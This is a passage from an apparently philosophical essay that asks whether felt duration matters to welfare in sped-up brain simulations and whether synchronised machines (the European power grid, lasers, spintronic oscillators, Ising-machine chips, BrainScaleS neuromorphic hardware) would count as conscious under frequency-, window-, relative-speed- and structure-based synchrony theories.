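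He considers two theories of felt duration. On the first, it depends on how fast a person's thoughts run compared with outside events. People in car accidents often report that everything happened in slow motion, perhaps because their thoughts were racing. If the whole world sped up along with the brain, their relative speed would stay the same and nobody would notice a change. The second theory measures felt duration by the number of separate perceptual frames in an experience, an idea that goes back to the biologist Karl Ernst von Baer. The copy's 0.36 milliseconds would contain as many frames as the original's hour. On either theory, a copy in an equally fast world would presumably feel that an hour had passed.

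Many people think that felt duration determines how bad a pain is. In *Subjective Duration*, Lee (2013) asks readers to choose between two sessions of equally intense pain, each an hour long. In one, all their neural processing runs twice as fast. That session would in some sense be like two hours of pain, so the common-sense choice is the other one. But Lee thinks that only very brief experiences have a felt length of their own, and that for longer ones there is only how long they seem in retrospect. If he is right, it is hard to say exactly how much more pain the faster session contains.

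Mogensen is also sceptical. He describes a case in which engineers record all the neural activity of a woman called Simone and, after her death, simulate it at different speeds. One simulation finishes in under an hour and another takes decades. If the simulations are conscious, it is tempting to say that they are equally good or bad for their subjects, who can't tell the difference between them.

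He replies that this assumes a way of pairing the moments of the two lives. If we pair moments that occur the same number of minutes after the start, the lives are easy to tell apart. If we pair moments by their place in subjective time, we have already assumed that subjective time is what counts. Allowing any pairing leads to a worse problem. If a mind with almost no memory is in constant pain for one second, and another is in the same pain for two, the longer pain seems worse. Yet we can pair each moment *t* of the shorter pain with the moment 2*t* of the longer one, and no paired moments will differ in how they feel.

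If brains oscillate, the moments of two pains can be paired in a more principled way, by physical state. In a brain oscillating at 40 Hz, a one-second pain spans 40 cycles and a two-second pain spans 80, so pairing *t* with 2*t* would match moments at different phases. A copy of that brain running at twice the speed would go through all 80 cycles in one second, and each of its states would match a state of the original during the two-second pain. This gives a reason to treat the copy's one-second pain as equivalent to the original's two-second pain without assuming anything about subjective time. It doesn't prove that the two pains are equally bad, since someone could still hold that the amount of suffering depends on clock time.

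Mogensen finds no account of felt duration that makes it matter to welfare in its own right. He thinks objective duration is a more plausible measure than it first appears, but takes seriously the possibility that neither is fundamental. If engineers left the fast copy in pain for an hour, its suffering would count as one hour measured by the clock, but as 1,141 years measured by the amount of brain activity it went through.

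## Synchronised machines as test cases: power grids, lasers and oscillator chips

Engineers have built many machines whose parts oscillate in step. Most run far faster or slower than any brain rhythm, but the largest, the electricity grid, oscillates at a frequency in the brain's gamma band.

### The electricity grid

The generators in conventional power stations are heavy rotors that turn in time with the current they produce. All the generators on one grid have to keep to the same frequency, which is 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. On 9 February 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined the continental European grid. It serves over 400 million customers, according to ENTSO-E (2025), the association of Europe's grid operators, and now stretches about 3,300 kilometres from Lisbon to Tallinn. (Light covers 6,000 kilometres in one 50 Hz cycle, so Hunt and Schooler's distance per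 cycle doesn't exclude it.)

Kim and Arenas (2026), in *Decentralization can hinder frequency synchronization in power grids through multiple phase transitions*, model a grid with a version of Kuramoto's equation that includes inertia:

*I*ᵢ d²θᵢ/d*t*² + *D*ᵢ dθᵢ/d*t* = *P*ᵢ + λ Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the phase at point *i* of the grid, measured against the common rotation, and *I*ᵢ and *D*ᵢ are the inertia and damping there. *P*ᵢ is the power produced at that point minus the power consumed, and it acts as a natural frequency. *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if a line connects points *i* and *j* and 0 if not, and λ is the most power a line can carry.

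When the grid is steady, the left-hand side is zero. Suppose a power station has a surplus of 500 megawatts and a single line that can carry 1,000. The sine must then be 0.5 in size, so the station runs 30 degrees ahead of the town at the other end, or 1.7 milliseconds at 50 Hz. The phase differences in a grid determine how much power flows along each line, and if all the phases were equal, no power would flow. Kim and Arenas write that a grid doesn't need "phase locking", apparently using the term to mean equal phases. Here it means stable phase differences, which a grid does need.

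If gamma-band locking were sufficient for consciousness, Europe's public power grid, which runs at 50 Hz, would be conscious. The separate 16.7 Hz supply used by German, Austrian and Swiss railways would not be, because its frequency is below the gamma band. The Baltic states would have left one conscious being and joined another when they disconnected from the Russian and Belarusian systems, which had regulated their frequency, and connected to the continental European grid. Anyone who finds these conclusions absurd has to identify something other than frequency that the public grid lacks.

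### Clocks and lasers

Two pendulum clocks on the same wall can synchronise because each swing slightly shakes the wall, which nudges the other clock. They tick about once a second, and their phases carry no information except the time.

In a laser, light bouncing between mirrors makes excited atoms emit more light in step with it. Behera, Chaurasiya and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-large mutually synchronized networks of 10 nm spin Hall nano-oscillators*, examined their devices with a 532-nanometre green laser. Its light has a frequency of about 564 terahertz (the speed of light divided by the wavelength), which is 14 trillion times the frequency of a 40 Hz brain rhythm. Engineers can use the phase of laser light to send data, but the phase of a laser pointer's light carries no message.

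The frequency view excludes the clocks because they are too slow and the laser because it is too fast. These are the wrong reasons, since slowing the laser's light to 40 Hz would not make it a better candidate for consciousness.

General resonance theory may accept that these machines are conscious. In *From Micro to Macro*, Young and colleagues use two coupled clocks to illustrate how simple systems combine into a larger one, and suggest that two such pairs could combine again. They don't say that the clocks feel anything, but the theory is panpsychist and the clocks resonate together, so the theory seems to imply that the pair has some minimal experience of its own. People who accept that implication can also accept a conscious grid as a consequence of the theory, so they wouldn't count it as an objection.

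### What theorists add to phase locking

Most synchrony theorists would rather add conditions that exclude the grid. One is that a conscious system must be capable of many different states. In integrated information theory, a system enters a particular conscious state by rapidly selecting it from a large repertoire. A laser whose atoms all emit in step has almost no repertoire. The condition also helps to explain why people can lose consciousness in seizures that increase synchrony, since a brain locked into one rhythm has fewer states available.

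The grid is harder to exclude on this basis. Its phases change whenever supply or demand changes, and the briefing on ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) maps how phase angles varied from place to place half an hour before the power failed. To exclude the grid, a theorist would have to say that these differences are of the wrong kind, perhaps because they have too little effect on what the grid does next.

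A brain also normally keeps changing which of its regions are locked together, as in metastability, whereas operators design grids to stay locked as a single group. During the 2025 blackout, Spain and Portugal lost synchronism with the rest of the continent at 12:33:19, and two seconds later the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. A grid can in principle be partially locked. In Kim and Arenas's simulations of 1,024 connected points, many of the consumers suddenly locked to the generators at one coupling strength, while others joined only as the coupling increased further.

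A theory that requires feedback does not exclude the clocks, the laser or the grid if feedback means only that the parts influence one another. *Latent resonances in oscillator networks* (2026) gives an example of this influence in simulated grids, where roughly doubling the damping at one point could increase the strongest power flow by up to 14%. To exclude the grid, a theorist needs to require something more specific, such as the exchange in Grossberg's theory between an incoming pattern and a learned expectation.

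The most demanding condition is that the oscillations must carry content, and that the content must not depend on someone outside the system to interpret it. Kraikivski (2019), in *Systems of Oscillators Designed for a Specific Conscious Percept*, mentions the common complaint that computers always need a user to interpret what they hold. He designed a set of oscillators in which the activity of each follows from the activity of all the others, through relations that match those within a percept. Suppose five oscillators stand for five points in a row. The connection between any two depends on the square of the distance between their points, so that

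*p*ᵢ = −(1/20) Σⱼ (*i* − *j*)² *p*ⱼ,

where *p*ᵢ is the activity of oscillator *i*. Oscillations of size −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 satisfy this equation, with the minus sign meaning half a cycle out of step. For the first oscillator, the sum is (1 × −1) + (4 × 0) + (9 × 1) + (16 × 2) = 40, and 40 divided by −20 is −2, as required.

Kraikivski hypothesises that a system with such relations can have the corresponding percept for as long as it maintains them. As far as anyone knows, the grid has no such relations. But a hobbyist could build five oscillators that have them, and few people would believe that those oscillators perceived a point in space, so the condition might be necessary but doesn't look sufficient.

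None of these conditions is stated in hertz. Speeding up or slowing down every process in a system by the same factor doesn't change the number of available patterns, the number of cycles between regroupings, the loops of influence or the relations in Kraikivski's equation. A theorist could require groups to re-form several times a second, but would then need a separate reason for choosing the second as the unit.

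### Chips made of oscillators

Romera, Talatchian and colleagues (2020), in *Binding events through the mutual synchronization of spintronic nano-neurons*, implemented binding by synchrony in hardware. They wired together three magnetic devices, each about 375 nanometres across, that oscillate at 150 to 450 MHz depending on the current through them. The devices influence one another through the microwave currents they produce and synchronise when their frequencies come within about 5 MHz of each other.

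The network had to recognise four cheeses from an invented data set, in which each cheese makes three neurons in a mouse fire with characteristic delays. Each spike starts a gradual change in the current through one oscillator, and so in that oscillator's frequency. When the network is tuned for Cheddar, Cheddar's delays bring the three frequencies together at the same moment, so the oscillators lock and their combined output jumps. With another cheese's delays, the three frequencies should never all meet. Romera and colleagues tuned the network for each cheese in turn, and it gave the correct response 94% of the time, compared with 96% for a simulation with identical, noiseless oscillators.

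In one Cheddar trial, the later spikes came 294 and 400 seconds after the first, and the oscillators locked after about 760 seconds. The network combined events several minutes apart, although its oscillators completed a cycle every few nanoseconds. The slowly changing currents preserved information about when the earlier spikes arrived. Romera and colleagues think such devices could recognise a pattern in a few tens of nanoseconds, which would make the window about ten billion times shorter without changing the oscillators' frequency. Frequency and integration window can therefore vary independently in a working device, so needing a long window is not a reason for a theory to require a slow rhythm.

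Larger chips use oscillators to solve optimisation problems. *An Electronic Ising Machine* (2025) lists one with 1,968 oscillators running at 1 GHz. In these chips, each oscillator is typically a ring of logic gates whose output keeps flipping. Connections between the rings push them towards the same phase or opposite phases. A common task is to divide a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each oscillator stands for a point, and its phase shows which group that point is in.

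In a triangle, for example, all three points are connected, so no division into two groups can separate every pair. The best division puts one point on one side and two on the other. Three oscillators that repelled one another equally would settle a third of a cycle apart, which gives no clear division. *A Probabilistic Behavioral RTL Simulation Framework for Probabilistic Compute Fabrics* (2026) explains that the chip therefore adds a signal at twice their frequency, which favours two phases half a cycle apart. One oscillator then ends up opposite the other two. The paper adds that small changes in the delay of the physical signals can lead to a different solution.

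*An FPGA-ASIC Co-Design Framework for Capacity-Constrained Physics-Based Ising Chips* (2026) describes a smaller chip with 45 oscillators and 990 adjustable connections, one for each pair. Its tasks include colouring maps and other networks so that no neighbours share a colour. Each oscillator can take one of two phases, so the chip has 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) possible patterns. The chip meets more of the added conditions than a laser does, because it has many states, its parts influence one another and its phases carry content. But its groups stop shifting once it reaches a solution, and its content comes from the engineers. They decide which oscillator stands for which point in the network, so the same pattern of phases could be the answer to a different problem.

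Adding more oscillators doesn't make a machine more like a brain. Behera and colleagues synchronised up to 105,000 magnetic oscillators in an area about 17 micrometres long and 4 wide. The oscillators influence one another partly through waves of magnetisation, and the researchers gave them no computing task. A related array of 48,750 oscillators ran at 26.2 GHz, and the width of its signal implies that the shared rhythm stayed regular for about 330,000 cycles. At 40 Hz, that many cycles would take more than two hours. By the conditions above, such an array is much more like a laser than like a cortex, where groups of neurons form and dissolve within a few cycles.

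### Neurons a thousand times faster

BrainScaleS-2, the accelerated chip from Heidelberg, is closer to a sped-up piece of brain. It has 512 analogue neurons and 131,072 synapses and runs a thousand times faster than biology, so a network that oscillated at 40 Hz in a brain would oscillate at 40 kHz on the chip. Heinemann and Schemmel (2026), in *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*, explain that each spike carries information only through its timing. Heavy traffic would change that timing, so their design lets a congested network drop spikes.

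They also propose routing chips to connect many BrainScaleS-2 chips. In simulation, a spike could pass from one router to the next in as little as 16 nanoseconds, less than a thousandth of a 40 kHz cycle. In the existing system that Ilmberger and Schemmel describe, a spike takes 4–5% of a cycle to get from chip to chip. The analogue circuits run continuously and can't be stopped, unlike a program.

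An older machine, BrainScaleS-1, typically runs 10,000 times faster than biology. *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues, 2024) describes using it to run a model of a small patch of cortex for 53 minutes, equivalent to more than a year of biological time. The neurons' firing rates remained stable and similar to those in a conventional simulation.

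The hardware network differed from the original model in more than speed. To fit the model onto the hardware, researchers reduced it from 80,000 neurons to 7,712 and replaced its fluctuating input with a steady current. They also lengthened the shortest synaptic time constants, which changed the ratios between timescales. Matching firing rates don't show that the phase relations, which a synchrony theory depends on, also match. The machine shows that hardware neurons can run this fast, but the structure-only view doesn't imply that this network was conscious, even if the patch of cortex would have been.

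On the relative-speed view, the speed of these machines could count against them. *The Operating System of the Neuromorphic BrainScaleS-1 System* (2020) notes that the hardware is not mainly meant for real-time connection to sensors and robots, but Ilmberger and Schemmel cite work on high-speed robotics with accelerated hardware.

### Physical and calculated oscillation

A program can also simulate oscillators without containing any. In his 2026 essay, Godfrey-Smith grants that a computer could represent brain rhythms, but says this is "not the same as having these rhythms as part of the machine itself". The machine he has in mind would need something like cell membranes, and its size and shape would affect its rhythms. He knows of no such hardware. Oscillator chips have physical rhythms, but they lack the interplay he describes in brains between the firing of individual cells and slower,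 more diffuse electrical activity.

Gonul and Taskin (2026), in *An ASIC Emulated Oscillator Ising/Potts Machine Solving Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, designed a digital chip that shows the difference clearly. It has 400 processing elements, each of which stores the phase of one imaginary oscillator as an 8-bit number, so the phase moves in steps of about 1.4 degrees. At each tick of a 200 MHz clock, every element compares its number with those of its neighbours and adjusts it:

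new phase = old phase − *h* × (sum of the neighbours' influences),

where *h* is a small step size. After a while, the chip adds a term that pushes each phase towards one of the permitted values. The equation leaves out the natural frequencies, as though the oscillators were being watched from a frame that rotates with them. The stored numbers are therefore compatible with oscillators at 40 Hz or at 1 GHz, and the frequency view can't say which frequency the calculation has.

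The chip does have a physical rhythm, its clock, which synchronises all 400 elements. But the clock drives the elements from outside, and its phase is unrelated to the phases they store. Almost every ordinary processor has this kind of synchrony.

Gonul and Taskin compared several ways of solving similar problems. The run times for the digital chip come from simulations of its finished layout.

| Method | What happens to the phases | Time for one run |
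|---|---|---|
| Physical ring oscillators (560 points) | Currents and voltages oscillate and influence one another | 50 nanoseconds |
| Digital chip (400 points) | 400 elements update stored numbers together | 5 microseconds |
| Graphics processor (400 points) | A program updates stored numbers | 64 milliseconds |
| Ordinary processor (400 points) | A program updates them on four parallel threads | 35.4 seconds |

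The ordinary processor takes seven million times as long as the digital chip to run the same algorithm. If only the order of the calculated phases mattered, the two would differ only in speed. But the structure-only view also requires the right causal connections. In the ring-oscillator chip, one oscillator's signal directly shifts the timing of another. The digital chip keeps some of this arrangement, since neighbouring elements affect each other's numbers through dedicated wires. In the ordinary processor, a few circuits process numbers stored in memory in turn. A defender of the structure-only view can reasonably accept the ring-oscillator chip, reject the ordinary processor and be unsure about the digital chip, but needs a rule for what counts as an oscillator.

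### What the four views imply

The table treats each view as a requirement, so "passes" means only that the view does not rule out the system. It uses 30–100 Hz as the required frequency and 250 milliseconds as the required window. For the structure-only view, it assumes a brain-like pattern that meets the added conditions.

| System | Frequency view | Window view | Relative-speed view | Structure-only view |
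|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pendulum clocks, about 1 Hz | Fails: too slow | Fails: they combine no events | Fails: they follow no events | Fails: almost no variety of patterns |
| European grid, 50 Hz | Passes | Unclear: disturbances last for seconds, but this may not be integration | Passes: 50 cycles for a change in demand that takes a second | Fails: one lasting group and no perceptual content |
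| Green laser, 564 THz | Fails: too fast | Fails: it combines no events | Fails: it follows no events | Fails: everything is in step |
| Three magnetic oscillators, 150–450 MHz | Fails: too fast | Passes: they combine spikes minutes apart | Fails by cycles per event, though slow currents let them follow the spikes | Fails: locking shows only whether one pattern is present |
| Ring-oscillator chip, 1 GHz | Fails: too fast | Fails: a run is too short | Fails: its problem does not change with time | Fails: it settles, and engineers assign the content |
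| BrainScaleS-2 with a 40 kHz rhythm | Fails: too fast | Fails if the window shrinks to 250 microseconds | Passes only with fast input | Passes if the network matches a brain in all relevant ratios and connections |
| Digital chip that calculates phases | No answer: the equation contains no frequency | Fails: a run takes 5 microseconds | Fails: its problem does not change with time | Unclear whether stored numbers count, but it fails for the same reasons as the ring-oscillator chip |

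The grid is the only system in the table that clearly meets the frequency view's requirement, and few people would consider it the best candidate for consciousness. Engineers could also meet the requirement easily. *An Electronic Ising Machine* lists a chip with 30 oscillators that run at 45 kHz. If engineers slowed every process in it a thousandfold, it would run at 45 Hz, inside the gamma band, and find the same solutions a thousand times more slowly. Someone who holds the frequency view can say that the slower chip still lacks something else that consciousness requires, but they would have to accept that if a chip had everything else, slowing it down could make it conscious.
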